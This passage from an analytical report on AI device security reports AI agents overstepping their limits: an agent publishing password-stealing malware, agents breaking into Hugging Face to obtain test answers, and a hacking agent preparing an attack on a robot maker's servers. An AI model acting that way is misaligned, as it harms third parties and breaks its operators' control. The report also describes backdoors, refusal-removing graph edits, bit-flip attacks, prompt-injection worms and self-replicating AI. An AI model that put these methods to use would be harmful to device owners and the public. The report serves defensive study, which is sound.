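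These are small models, and the researchers made the poisoned data themselves. The attack also needs a minimum amount of that data, about 500 lists in the German experiment. Still, the finding undermines the sensible precaution of training a test model on new data first. A robot company might find nothing wrong with examples bought from a contractor and mix them into its main training set, where they could create a backdoor.

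Removing bad examples is hard even when no attacker is involved. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted habits in Google's Gemini, including confusion about dates. Another model had written the fine-tuning examples. For some habits, deleting a set of these examples did not help, but replacing the model that wrote the answers did.

### Backdoors in models that drive robots

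Vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. The robot chooses a new movement many times during a task, so an attacker who plants a backdoor in such a model needs it to control a long run of movements, not just cause one wrong answer.

Researchers have now done this on physical robots. In *AttackVLA* (2025), the trigger combined a phrase in the instruction with an ordinary object in view, which was a popcorn container in simulation and a blue cube in the tests on a real robot. When the phrase and the object were both present, the model carried out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. Otherwise, it worked normally.

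*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) examines how little training data an attacker needs to poison. With few poisoned examples, it is hard to keep control of a robot over many steps without harming its normal performance. The researchers used a computer to design a more effective trigger object, and then needed to poison only 1% of the training data. In trials on a real robot, the attack could sustain control through a whole movement.

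A trigger can be something a person would not notice. *State Backdoor* (2026) used the robot arm's starting position, so an inspector checking the camera images for strange stickers or objects would find none. The attack worked more than 90% of the time in tests on five models and five real-world tasks, without reducing performance on ordinary tasks. *StepTrigger* (2026) extends the idea to legged robots, using the robot's contact state as the trigger. It warns that a corrupted planning model could send a robot along an unsafe route or into a collision.

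These attacks assume that the attacker can tamper with the robot's training data. People usually have to record robot demonstrations one at a time, so a manufacturer can find out who made them much more easily than it can find out who wrote a web page. That protection is weaker if the manufacturer downloads a model that a stranger has already trained.

### Files that run code when someone loads them

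A model file can also carry ordinary malicious software, and criminals have used this method repeatedly. Some older file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain commands that the computer runs as it loads the model, so the harm is done before anyone uses it. The attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning. Verma and Patel cite a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face.

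ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes another case, which JFrog found on 24 November 2026. An AI agent had published what looked like a version of a small Llama model, but the files had no parameters and contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. The first machine the program compromised was the agent's own. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back data from a real victim.

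Data-only formats largely solve this problem. The loading program reads numbers and text from the file and doesn't need to run any of it as code, so the file can take over a computer only if the loading program has a flaw. But the numbers and text can still be harmful.

GGUF is a popular file format for running models on one's own computer. Each GGUF file includes a chat template, which contains text and formatting rules that the software applies to every prompt. An attacker who changes the template can build a prompt injection into the file, adding instructions to every conversation without altering any of the model's parameters.

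*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker placed a Windows program at the end of the files, after the parameters, in a section that loading software does not read. The program gives an outsider control of the computer, but it can't start by itself. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model would print a command to unpack the program, but someone still had to run that command. There were therefore probably far fewer victims than downloads, despite the article's title.

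*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled the five models, but that one copy was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models. A Windows trojan would not run on most phones or robots, but it could run on the computer of an engineer preparing a robot's software. An intruder with access to that computer could alter the model before the company signs it.

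Five in 3.27 million is a low rate, which is fairly reassuring about this type of attack. But Düzgün scanned for tampered templates and hidden programs, so the results don't show whether the parameters contain backdoors. A data-only file can still contain corrupted parameters, or even malware stored inside the parameters. Verma and Patel describe EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that hid a program in the least significant digits of a model's parameters with little effect on the model's performance. Such a program does nothing until other software extracts it.

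### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An attacker who broke into a model repository could replace a model that people already trust, without having to persuade anyone to download a new one. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models got into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications hosted on the site. The company makes a stronger claim about its own published software, saying it verified that the software was clean.

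OpenAI (2026) reports that it was testing its models' hacking ability and that the agents broke in to get the answers to the test. Nothing in either company's account suggests that they were trying to alter anyone's model. The outcome is reassuring for people who downloaded models that week, but it is poor evidence that Hugging Face could have stopped an intruder who did want to alter them. Dubach (2026) similarly argues that Hugging Face's finding that no unauthorised change to the site's software had shipped does not establish that the agents lacked the access to make one.

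A device maker can compare hashes to detect whether someone replaced a model after the company downloaded it, but this won't reveal whether the model was already corrupt.

It is harder to say how often anyone has used corrupted parameters in a real attack. Souly and colleagues, Clarke and colleagues and the robot researchers all planted the backdoors they studied. Verma and Patel list a 2023 case of backdoored models spreading through online stores of packaged software, but their one-line entry names no victim. Counting known cases is also a poor way to compare corrupted parameters with malicious files. Security software can recognise a malicious file such as a password stealer, and victims may notice the theft, but a backdoor in the parameters may give no sign until someone uses the trigger.

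## Altering a model that is already on the device

A model that is intact when it leaves its maker can still be changed on the device. A device such as a phone or robot stores the model as a file containing its parameters and usually a computational graph, which lists the model's operations and their order. To run the model, the device copies it into working memory. An attacker can alter the stored parameters, the stored graph or the copy in memory, and a check that detects one of these changes may miss the others.

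### The stored file

The simplest attack is to replace the model file. On Android, an app's model usually comes inside the app's package, where other apps can't overwrite it. An attacker with administrator rights can still replace the file directly, but one without them has to alter a copy of the whole app and persuade people to install it, for instance from an unofficial app store.

Attackers can often obtain the original model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study in which researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps, and a tool that could reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 leading apps despite protections such as encryption. The aim was to copy the models, not alter them, but an attacker with a copy can prepare and test changes in private.

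Some attacks don't require a copy of the model. *Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes replacing some of a model's parameters with a piece that carries a backdoor. The attacker only has to know the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, and many apps use well-known published architectures. A physical object in front of the camera can trigger the backdoor. Attackers can also alter a model to hide ordinary malicious software in it, as in the EvilModel demonstration. *MalModel* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked on 41% of the apps with on-device models.

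An altered model file remains after restarts until an update or reinstallation replaces it. Comparing its hash with the approved file's hash would reveal the change. Android also requires every app to be signed, and changing the model inside a package invalidates the developer's signature. The attacker has to sign the altered app with a different key, so Android will refuse to install it as an update to the genuine app. This check doesn't protect someone installing the app for the first time.

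Hashing the model alone is not enough if the attacker can change the rest of the app. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack on the code that prepares images before they reach the model. It worked on 81.56% of 320 apps built with ML Kit, Google's toolkit for adding models to apps. The attack required no knowledge of the model and left the model file unchanged.

### The graph that orders the model's operations

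Phone apps often contain a compiled model, a compact version that can make predictions but can't easily be trained further. This makes it hard to add a backdoor through training. *DeepPayload* (2021) instead added operations to the model's computation graph that detect a trigger in the input and change the model's output when it is present.

The added detector recognised its trigger 93.5% of the time. It delayed the answer by less than 2 milliseconds and reduced the model's accuracy by at most 1.4%. The attack worked on 54 of 116 real Android apps, and *DeepPayload* notes that some of these were popular and important for security. The result is now five years old, and few researchers seem to have followed it up. Of the 17 attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, only *DeepPayload* and the attack on image preparation concern the integrity of on-device models, so it is unclear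 how many current apps are vulnerable.

Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, altered the graphs of two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. They used ONNX, a common file format for moving models between systems. They compared each model's internal activity on 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests and found a pattern associated with refusing. They then added operations to the graph that remove this pattern whenever a request contains a secret phrase. Every original parameter keeps its value, but the graph gains a new list of numbers that describes the pattern.

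Before the change, every attempt to get harmful answers from the two models failed. Afterwards, the secret phrase made Phi-3 mini comply with 62% of harmful requests and Llama 3.2 3B with 70%. Answers took about 5 milliseconds (1.2%) longer, a delay no owner would notice. The researchers also disguised the test for the phrase as ordinary arithmetic, so an inspector searching the graph for an obvious "if" would not find one.

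An altered graph can do more than remove refusals. Removing them may not seem like much of an attack, because anyone who wants a model without refusals can download one. Schulz and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which a trigger made Phi-3 mini produce a fixed phrase, and another in which a person-recognition model failed to recognise a particular individual, which would be a serious weakness in a security camera.

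The attacker needs the same access as for altering parameters, and the change lasts as long as the file does. It might survive further training, as similar changes to image models have, but Schulz and colleagues did not test this. Hashing only the parameters will miss the change, but a manufacturer can easily detect it by hashing the graph as well, because the hash will no longer match.

Schulz and colleagues also suggest a public list of hashes for trusted models' graphs. Such a list would help people who use a published model unchanged. Device makers, though, usually run software that rearranges the graph to make it faster, and the result no longer matches the list. The rearranging can also change the model's answers, so a small change in accuracy is poor evidence of tampering. Schulz and colleagues cite tests by Louloudakis and Rajan on more than 500 models, in which nearly 30% of the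 classification models differed in accuracy after ONNX's optimiser was applied.

### How one bit can change a number enormously

Working memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. If the charge in a cell changes enough, the bit flips, which changes the model parameter it belongs to but not the model file in storage.

The effect depends on which bit flips. A common format uses 32 bits for each parameter: one for the sign (s), eight for the exponent (E), which sets the scale, and 23 for a fraction (m), which supplies the detail. The value is

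v = (−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + m)

A parameter of 0.75, for example, is 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its sign bit is 0, its fraction is 0.5 and its exponent field holds 126 (01111110 in binary). The table shows the result of flipping a single bit.

| Bit that flips | Effect on the stored fields | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | m rises by about 0.0000001 | 0.75000006 |
| Second fraction bit | m goes from 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.875 |
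| Sign bit | s goes from 0 to 1 | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | E goes from 126 to 127 | 1.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | E goes from 126 to 254 | about 2.55 × 10³⁸ |

The highest exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. In an example from *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025), 0.002 becomes 6.8 × 10³⁵. Most parameters lie between −1 and 1, where this bit is always 0. After the flip, one term in a unit's sum can be so large that the others no longer matter, and the error passes into every later layer.

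In simulations for *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), flipping the highest exponent bit of one randomly chosen parameter made ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, fail completely. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed the same kind of failure on a real NVIDIA graphics card, where a single flip reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to as little as 0.02%. That model used 16-bit numbers, in which changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a parameter by 65,536. In tests on models with 32-bit numbers, none of the bits the researchers could flip on that card was the highest exponent bit, and the damage was limited.

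*GPUHammer* and most other attacks of this kind use Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. Software that accesses one row of memory cells very rapidly can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows. The attacker needs to run code on the device but doesn't need permission to write to the model's part of memory. Researchers have demonstrated Rowhammer on phones and servers, and even with JavaScript on a web page.

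### A backdoor made by flipping one bit

An owner will soon notice a model that gets everything wrong. A backdoor requires a smaller change that has little effect until the trigger appears. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that inserts a backdoor by flipping a single bit.

The researchers chose a parameter in the model's last layer, where each unit adds up the evidence for one possible answer. Suppose that, in a model that reads road signs, the parameter multiplies a signal sent to the unit for "90 km/h", and flipping one bit raises the parameter from 0.75 to 1.5. On an ordinary picture, the signal might be 0.1, so the parameter's contribution rises from 0.075 to 0.15, which will rarely change the answer. The researchers then computed a faint image pattern that raises the signal to about 10. When the pattern is present, the altered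 parameter contributes about 15, and the model answers "90 km/h".

The attack needs both the flip and the pattern. The strong signal also reaches the units for the other answers, so without the flip the pattern doesn't consistently produce any one answer. On images from ten categories, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 14% of the time with the pattern alone, 10% with the flip alone, which is no better than chance, and 99.96% with both.

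Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on four image classifiers, including a vision transformer, a newer type of model. They report that, on average, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and lowered accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. The road-sign model's accuracy fell by 0.16 points from about 91%, and it misread 99.35% of the signs that carried the pattern. Earlier backdoor methods needed about 20 to 2,100 flips on the same four models.

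These figures measure how well the backdoor works once the right bit has flipped, not how often an attacker would succeed in flipping it. The tests used still images, so they don't show that one flip could make a phone agent send money or a robot follow a chosen path.

Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the model's parameters and a small set of ordinary images, and can run a program on the same machine as the model. They demonstrated the memory attack on two desktop computers. The change lasts only until the device reloads the model or restarts, unless someone saves the altered copy. The stored file's hash still matches, so a check would have to examine the copy in memory, and an attacker could flip the bit between checks.

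Updating the model gives limited protection. The researchers trained each model further and then adapted the attack by trying flips of other exponent bits in the same parameters. The adapted attack succeeded on average 1% to 13% of the time, depending on the model, across all the combinations of parameter and pattern they had prepared. But an attacker needs only one combination, and the best ones still worked about 99% of the time.

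Even checking the parameters in memory would miss some attacks. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped a bit in the code that runs the model, not in the model itself. This ruined the model's accuracy but didn't plant a backdoor. Known defences missed the attack because they examine only the model.

Attackers can corrupt a running model through hardware as well as software. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found that physically disturbing the chip that ran a robot's model could cause hazardous arm movements.

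### Whether bit flips would work on ordinary devices

Phones mostly use quantized models, which store parameters as small whole numbers to save space. An 8-bit whole number runs from −128 to 127, and flipping one bit changes it by at most 128. A single flip therefore can't produce the huge values in the table, which makes these models harder to break with a random flip.

OneFlip does not apply to quantized models, but *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a one-bit backdoor that does, so quantization is not a dependable defence. Keeping the parameters secret may not be dependable either. Most earlier attacks on quantized models required the exact parameter values, but *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) aims to remove that requirement.

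The memory chips are a bigger obstacle, because only a few cells in a chip will flip and their positions differ from one chip to another. Li, Meng and colleagues found 22,918 such cells among the hundreds of billions of bits in two computers. Each model had hundreds or thousands of suitable parameters, and the researchers could move the one they chose to a vulnerable cell, so they did not have to rely on one being there by chance.

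*ROBBIN* (2026) argues that earlier attacks, including OneFlip, assume the attacker can flip any bit, and that their published results usually reflect one favourable outcome on one device. Rowhammer can also flip unintended bits, and a stray flip in an exponent can wreck the model and expose the attack. This is a strong objection to any claim that the same flip would work across a whole fleet of phones, but a weaker one if the attacker is willing to study a particular machine. *ROBBIN* tries to design attacks around the weak cells of each device.

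### Reaching protected memory through an AI accelerator

Many devices run their models on an AI accelerator, a chip or part of a chip designed for the arithmetic that models need. The operating system normally prevents an app from accessing memory that belongs to other apps or to the operating system itself. These restrictions don't apply to the accelerator, which also reads and writes memory but has little information about which program each part belongs to. A malicious app may therefore be able to get the accelerator to read or write memory that the app itself can't. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack.

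*Speed Kills* (Danduri and Machiry, 2026) examined seven accelerators, from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, and found the attack feasible on six. The paper estimates that this affects more than 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices. The manufacturers acknowledged the findings.

The flaw is a general way into protected memory, so it matters well beyond AI models. An app that could use it to write to another app's memory could alter any number of a model's parameters there, without the uncertainty of Rowhammer. The change would still disappear when the device reloaded the model, and the stored file would still pass its check.

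Danduri and Machiry propose checking the accelerator's memory requests when needed, which slowed the accelerator by about 15% in a simulation. That slowdown seems acceptable for a robot or a car, though the researchers have not yet measured it on a real device.

### Whether an attacker would have easier options

Someone who can already run programs on a device, or open it up, may have no reason to attack its model. Li, Meng and colleagues accept much of this objection and judge the practical risk of OneFlip to be low, because many companies keep their models confidential and an attacker may struggle to get a program onto the right machine. According to SecurityWeek's *OneFlip*, criminals who want money prefer easier targets, but elite government hackers might use the technique. As of August 2025, nobody had reported its use outside research, according to Johnivan (2025) in *AI Security Threat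 OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*.

The weaknesses that let an attacker alter a model often have more direct uses. Researchers have used Rowhammer to gain extra privileges on phones and servers. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack through the graphics card that can give an intruder administrator control of the whole computer. The intruder can then steal files directly, or replace the model file instead of flipping bits in it. Horvath and colleagues similarly note that an attacker can simply install an altered model on a device that doesn't protect its storage and startup software.

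Qiang Zeng, who co-wrote the OneFlip paper, told SecurityWeek that the risk is high if the attacker has moderate resources and knowledge, which is a more worrying assessment than the paper's. He argues that attackers can often get a model's parameters because companies such as Meta and Google release many of their models, and the studies that extracted models from Android apps support him on this. He also argues that an attacker's program could share a cloud computer with the model, or run in the browser of a phone that has the model on it. This is less convincing for phones, because an attacker who can run code in a browser would still find it hard to flip one chosen bit, and his team demonstrated OneFlip only on desktop computers.

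The objection is weakest when the model can do things the attacker can't, such as operate other apps on a phone. An attacker who controls only an ordinary app would gain a lot by altering the model behind the phone maker's assistant, if a memory flaw made that possible. On a well-protected robot, where the attacker can't change the stored model, the copy in memory may be the best remaining target.

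An altered model is also harder to find than a malicious program, which helps an attacker stay hidden. A backdoor made by flipping bits in memory disappears whenever the device reloads the model, so an attacker who wants the backdoor to work months later would do better to change the stored parameters or the graph. For most manufacturers, protecting the whole stored file is therefore more urgent than defending against bit flips.

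## How one compromised model or device harms many others

An attacker who captures one device or corrupts one model can harm many people in four main ways. A captured phone gives the attacker access to its owner's accounts and any equipment linked to them. A corrupted model or software update reaches every device that installs it. An infected device can infect others. Many captured devices acting at once can overload something they all depend on, such as a power grid.

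A single infection or fault in ordinary software has already harmed many computers. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have caused billions of dollars of damage, and one faulty update stopped millions of computers in a day. The evidence that AI assistants can infect one another comes from researchers' test networks, and the evidence on attacking power grids through household appliances comes from simulations.

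### From a phone to everything its owner can reach

Many websites let people reset a password with an emailed link or a texted code, so whoever controls a phone can often take over its owner's accounts one after another. They can also use the phone's assistant to operate connected equipment, such as the windows, boiler and lights that researchers controlled through Gemini.

An attacker who had captured thousands of phones used to be limited by the need for someone to read what was on them. Steinhardt expected AI to remove this limit. In the 2015 conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded, he suggested that AI could help hackers make sense of large quantities of stolen personal data and so impersonate the people it came from. Language models now have this ability, since they can summarise a mailbox and imitate its owner's style.

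The damage usually stops at one household or workplace unless the device has access to something larger. Some robots have that access by design. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, and found that it sent data from its sensors and software to remote servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that an AI hacking agent running on the robot found that any program there could read the certificates that identify the robot to Unitree's servers. The agent planned to use the certificates to attack those servers. It prepared the attack but did not carry it out, so the impact listed for the readable certificates, "complete system compromise", is a prediction. If the prediction is right, an intruder could get from one robot to the servers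 that other Unitree robots connect to.

### One model or update on a million devices

Suppose a company has a million devices in use, and each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the break-ins are independent, about 1,000 devices will be compromised that year. If all the devices instead run one shared model with a 0.1% chance of being corrupted, the average is still 1,000, but either every device is compromised or none is. The table adds an intermediate case, with ten models running on 100,000 devices each.

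| Arrangement | Average number compromised | What happens in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Each device at risk independently | 1,000 | Almost always between 900 and 1,100 |
| Ten different models, each at 0.1% | 1,000 | 99% chance of none; about 1% chance of 100,000 or, very rarely, more |
| One shared model at 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.9% chance of none; 0.1% chance of all 1,000,000 |

A company in the last row can't tell from ten years without an incident whether its risk is 0.1% or 5% a year. At 0.1%, it will almost certainly get through ten years without one. At 5%, which would be alarming, it would still have a 60% chance of doing so.

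The average also doesn't show that failures do more harm when many happen at once. Garages can repair 1,000 cars scattered across a country without much trouble, but a million cars that fail on the same morning block the roads and overwhelm the people who would fix them.

The 2015 Jeep recall showed how one flaw can affect a whole fleet. The security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep Cherokee over the internet through its entertainment system's mobile connection. They could cut power to the wheels and, at low speed, disable the brakes. They demonstrated this on a single car with a journalist at the wheel, but Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles because they all had the same flawed software. The company mailed owners a USB stick with the repair, which was a slow way to fix a flaw that attackers could exploit from anywhere.

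In July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American security company, accidentally sent a faulty update to the whole fleet of Windows computers it protects. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million computers had crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. Many of the computers could not start properly, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. The outage shows how little time a maker has to react once a bad update is out, though not how easily an attacker could take over such an update.

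Attackers have also used software updates to cause harm deliberately. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017, began with hijacked updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that it caused about $10 billion of damage, although its makers had designed it to limit the harm to Ukraine.

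These cases all involved ordinary software. A corrupted model would reach devices through the same kind of update, but it would be harder to notice. People notice within minutes when an update crashes their computers, whereas a model with a backdoor works normally on every device until the trigger appears. The attacker could target one person's device out of a million, or wait to attack all of them at a critical time.

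### When devices infect one another

An attacker who can't reach a maker's update system may be able to start with one device and let the infection spread. Whether it does depends on a number called R, the average number of other devices that each infected device goes on to infect:

R = contacts × success rate

If an infected device contacts five others and each attempt works 10% of the time, R is 0.5. The first device infects half a device on average, that half infects a quarter, and so on. The total is

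1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

which is 2 devices when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. Above 1, the sum has no limit, so the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of vulnerable devices or somebody stops it. It can still die out early by luck. A defence that halves the success rate is therefore worth a great deal if it takes R from 1.6 to 0.8, and much less if it takes R from 8 to 4.

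Ordinary worms have passed this threshold many times. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from WannaCry, another worm of 2017, at about $1 billion. It might have been far worse without an accidental off switch in the program, which halted it after seven hours. They think worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have cost around $100 billion. Household devices have had outbreaks too. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis and colleagues, 2017) reports that Mirai, a program that took over internet-connected cameras and routers by trying factory-set passwords, infected about 600,000 devices at its peak.

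AI assistants can also spread an infection without a software flaw. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes Morris II, which used prompts that made an AI application copy them into its output, which then reached other applications. A later attack, Prompt Infection, spread the same way between agents that communicate directly.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to messaging services. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. The attacker's message gets the assistant to save instructions in its own settings, which it reads at every start. Those instructions include passing the message on. Across 2,250 trials with five models, the attack completed the whole cycle 63% of the time. The rate ranged from 84% for the most compliant model, Minimax-M2.5,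 to 40% for the most resistant, Kimi-K2.5.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues then assumed that each assistant meets five others per round. That gives an R of 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2 for Kimi-K2.5. In their projection for 40,000 assistants using Minimax-M2.5, the infection comes close to its maximum in seven or eight rounds. Even if owners cleaned half of the infected assistants every round, 37% to 58% would stay infected, depending on the model.

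The success rates are measurements, but the five contacts and the well-mixed network are assumptions. Many people's assistants never talk to a stranger's assistant. If an assistant has to ask its owner before sending a message, and the owner reads the request, it would also pass on fewer copies.

In the trials, the instructions also spread less far when assistants passed them on in their own words. The wording grew vaguer with each retelling, and these chains averaged 3.0 steps out of a possible five. Links and add-on packages kept the text intact, and chains that used them averaged 4.1 and 4.8 steps respectively.

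An R of 2 or 4.2 understates the danger in one respect, though. These figures cover infections in a single round, while the formula for the size of an outbreak includes every infection a device causes before someone cleans it. The attacker's instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials, so an assistant that infected an average of only 0.5 others per round could still infect several over a month. Some assistants refused to carry out the harmful command but still passed the message on, so a filter that blocks only that command would not stop the message from spreading.

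For robots, the number of contacts may matter more than the success rate. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that anyone within Bluetooth range of a Unitree G1 could gain full control of it through a flaw in the way it accepts Wi-Fi settings. The encryption keys that should have prevented this were the same in every unit. Makris told the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2025 that an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots nearby and take them over. Such an infection would probably die out among robots in separate houses, because R is close to zero when no other robot is within range, but it could infect all the Unitree robots in a warehouse or at a trade fair. The published assessment shows that a robot can be captured this way, but the claim that robots could infect each other in a chain is an inference from it.

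The Jeep's mobile connection put far more cars within reach than Bluetooth would have. Miller and Valasek also inferred that a worm could spread between cars, since an infected car could look for other vulnerable ones, but they did not build one.

### Worms that carry their own model

Until recently, a worm could use only the attacks its author had put into it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one that generates a new attack for each machine. It runs on an open model small enough for a single powerful graphics card. When the worm takes over a machine with such a card, it installs a copy of the model there. Infected devices that are too weak to run the model send their queries to a machine that can.

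The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux and Windows computers and small connected devices. Over seven days it copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them, or 61.8%. Only 44% of break-in attempts succeeded, mostly because the model made errors in the attack code, but other copies kept trying. The worm also read published advisories and used them to exploit flaws that became public after its model's training had ended.

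The researchers planted at least one flaw in every machine, so the 61.8% figure doesn't show how the worm would perform on a well-maintained network. They also gave the worm ready-made tools for copying itself. To run many tests at once, they supplied its computing power from a shared pool, which may have made it spread faster than it would have alone. In a separate test with real graphics cards, the worm installed and started its own model in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

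In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic tested whether small models could set themselves up on much cheaper hardware, such as off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got the necessary software running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models still made mistakes when they had to complete all the steps in order, but a larger open model, GLM-5.2, could complete the whole sequence in the simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026.

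Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reports two limits. The target devices accepted remote commands without a password, and preparing a device took 28 to 150 hours, depending on the model. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect the number of infected devices to double every few days, which is slow for a worm. At three days per doubling, one infected device would still become a million in about two months if nobody intervened. The worm would also be hard to shut down because it has no central server to switch off.

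Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that larger models could spread unnoticed, because a leading model fills hundreds of gigabytes and moving that much data across a monitored company network should attract attention. The objection is sound for those models but weaker for a nine-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and roughly 5 when compressed to four bits. It is also weaker for devices such as televisions, whose network traffic few people monitor. *Personality self-replicators* points out that an assistant's character may depend on a few text files, so a worm made of prompts doesn't have to move a model at all.

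### Whether a well-defended monoculture is safer than variety

Eckersley worried that in a monoculture, one break-in compromises every identical system, which is the usual argument for variety. But in a conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded, he said it was an open question whether variety is safer, because a monoculture that has received heavy investment can be very hard to break into. He thought the answer would be valuable to anyone deciding how to deploy AI securely.

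Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose a shared model has a probability p₁ of being corrupted, and the alternative is k different models, each with a probability p₂ and an equal share of the N devices. If harm is simply proportional to the number of devices, the shared model is better whenever p₁ is smaller than p₂. If harm grows with the square of the number, which is a crude way to represent overwhelmed repair services, the expected harms are

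shared model: p₁ × cN²

k models: k × p₂ × c(N/k)² = p₂ × cN²/k

where c is a constant. (The second line ignores the small extra harm from two models failing together.) Now the shared model is better only if p₁ is smaller than p₂/k. With ten models as the alternative, it has to be ten times harder to corrupt than each of them.

The best argument that one company's extra investment could achieve this is that a single company can fix a problem for all its users at once. When Google improved the filter that protects Gemini on its own servers, owners had nothing to install. WannaCry and NotPetya exploited a Windows flaw for which a fix had existed for months, as Guan and colleagues note, and harmed machines whose owners hadn't installed it. Similarly, OpenClaw's own sandbox, which cuts the assistant off from the rest of the computer, stopped AgentWorm completely, but Zhang, Wei and colleagues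 found no public configuration with the crucial protections switched on, which a single maker could have done for everybody.

Using a variety of models also adds to the work of checking them. Eckersley thought the work done on one learned system might not carry over to the next. If it doesn't, ten models must each be checked separately, and some of their makers will skip the checks.

The evidence that variety limits harm comes mainly from attacks on one component. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), which Google commissioned, gives the example of XZ Utils, a compression tool used throughout Linux. In 2024 someone hid code in it that could let an intruder into other people's computers. Linux distributions were using different versions, and not all had adopted the corrupted ones. Much of that protection came from delay, because an engineer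 discovered the code before the slower distributions had updated. A single maker can get some of the same benefit by releasing updates in stages.

NCC Group adds that variety lets people switch. A company that learns of a serious flaw in its browser can move to another for a week, if its systems allow that. But the owner of a robot built around one maker's model usually has no second model to switch to.

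But variety protects devices only if they fail in different ways, and AI is weakening that protection. Guan and colleagues' test network contained many versions of Linux and Windows, which would have stopped a worm with a single built-in attack, but their worm generated a different attack for each. Prompt injection can work across models even without a separate attack for each one. All five models in the AgentWorm trials were vulnerable, and the attack worked about as well against Hermes Agent, an independently developed assistant, after the researchers adapted the messages.

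Products that look different can also share a security flaw. Two companies that fine-tune the same published model may both inherit its backdoor, and two different models may run on accelerator chips with the same confused-deputy flaw. Eckersley gave a related example from phones, whose baseband chips (which handle the mobile connection) had well-documented flaws that let outsiders take control remotely.

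So the better choice depends on the attack. Variety is worthwhile against corrupted parameters, because a backdoor planted in one model doesn't help the attacker on devices that run an unrelated one. It achieves little against prompt injection, where a maker that can repair every device quickly is more useful. A critical service could reasonably combine the two by using one well-maintained model for everyday work and keeping an unrelated one as a backup. Eckersley recommended something similar for critical systems, a spare copy of essential parts with no network connection. Nobody seems to have measured the trade-off for learned models on real devices, so his question is still open.

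### Many appliances and one power grid

An electricity grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. If demand jumps, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. Overloaded power lines also disconnect, which shifts their load onto other lines, so a disturbance can cascade.

An attacker who controlled a million one-kilowatt appliances could switch them all on at once, adding a gigawatt of demand, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The Gemini demonstrations make this plausible, since a calendar invitation was enough to turn on a boiler, though in only one home.

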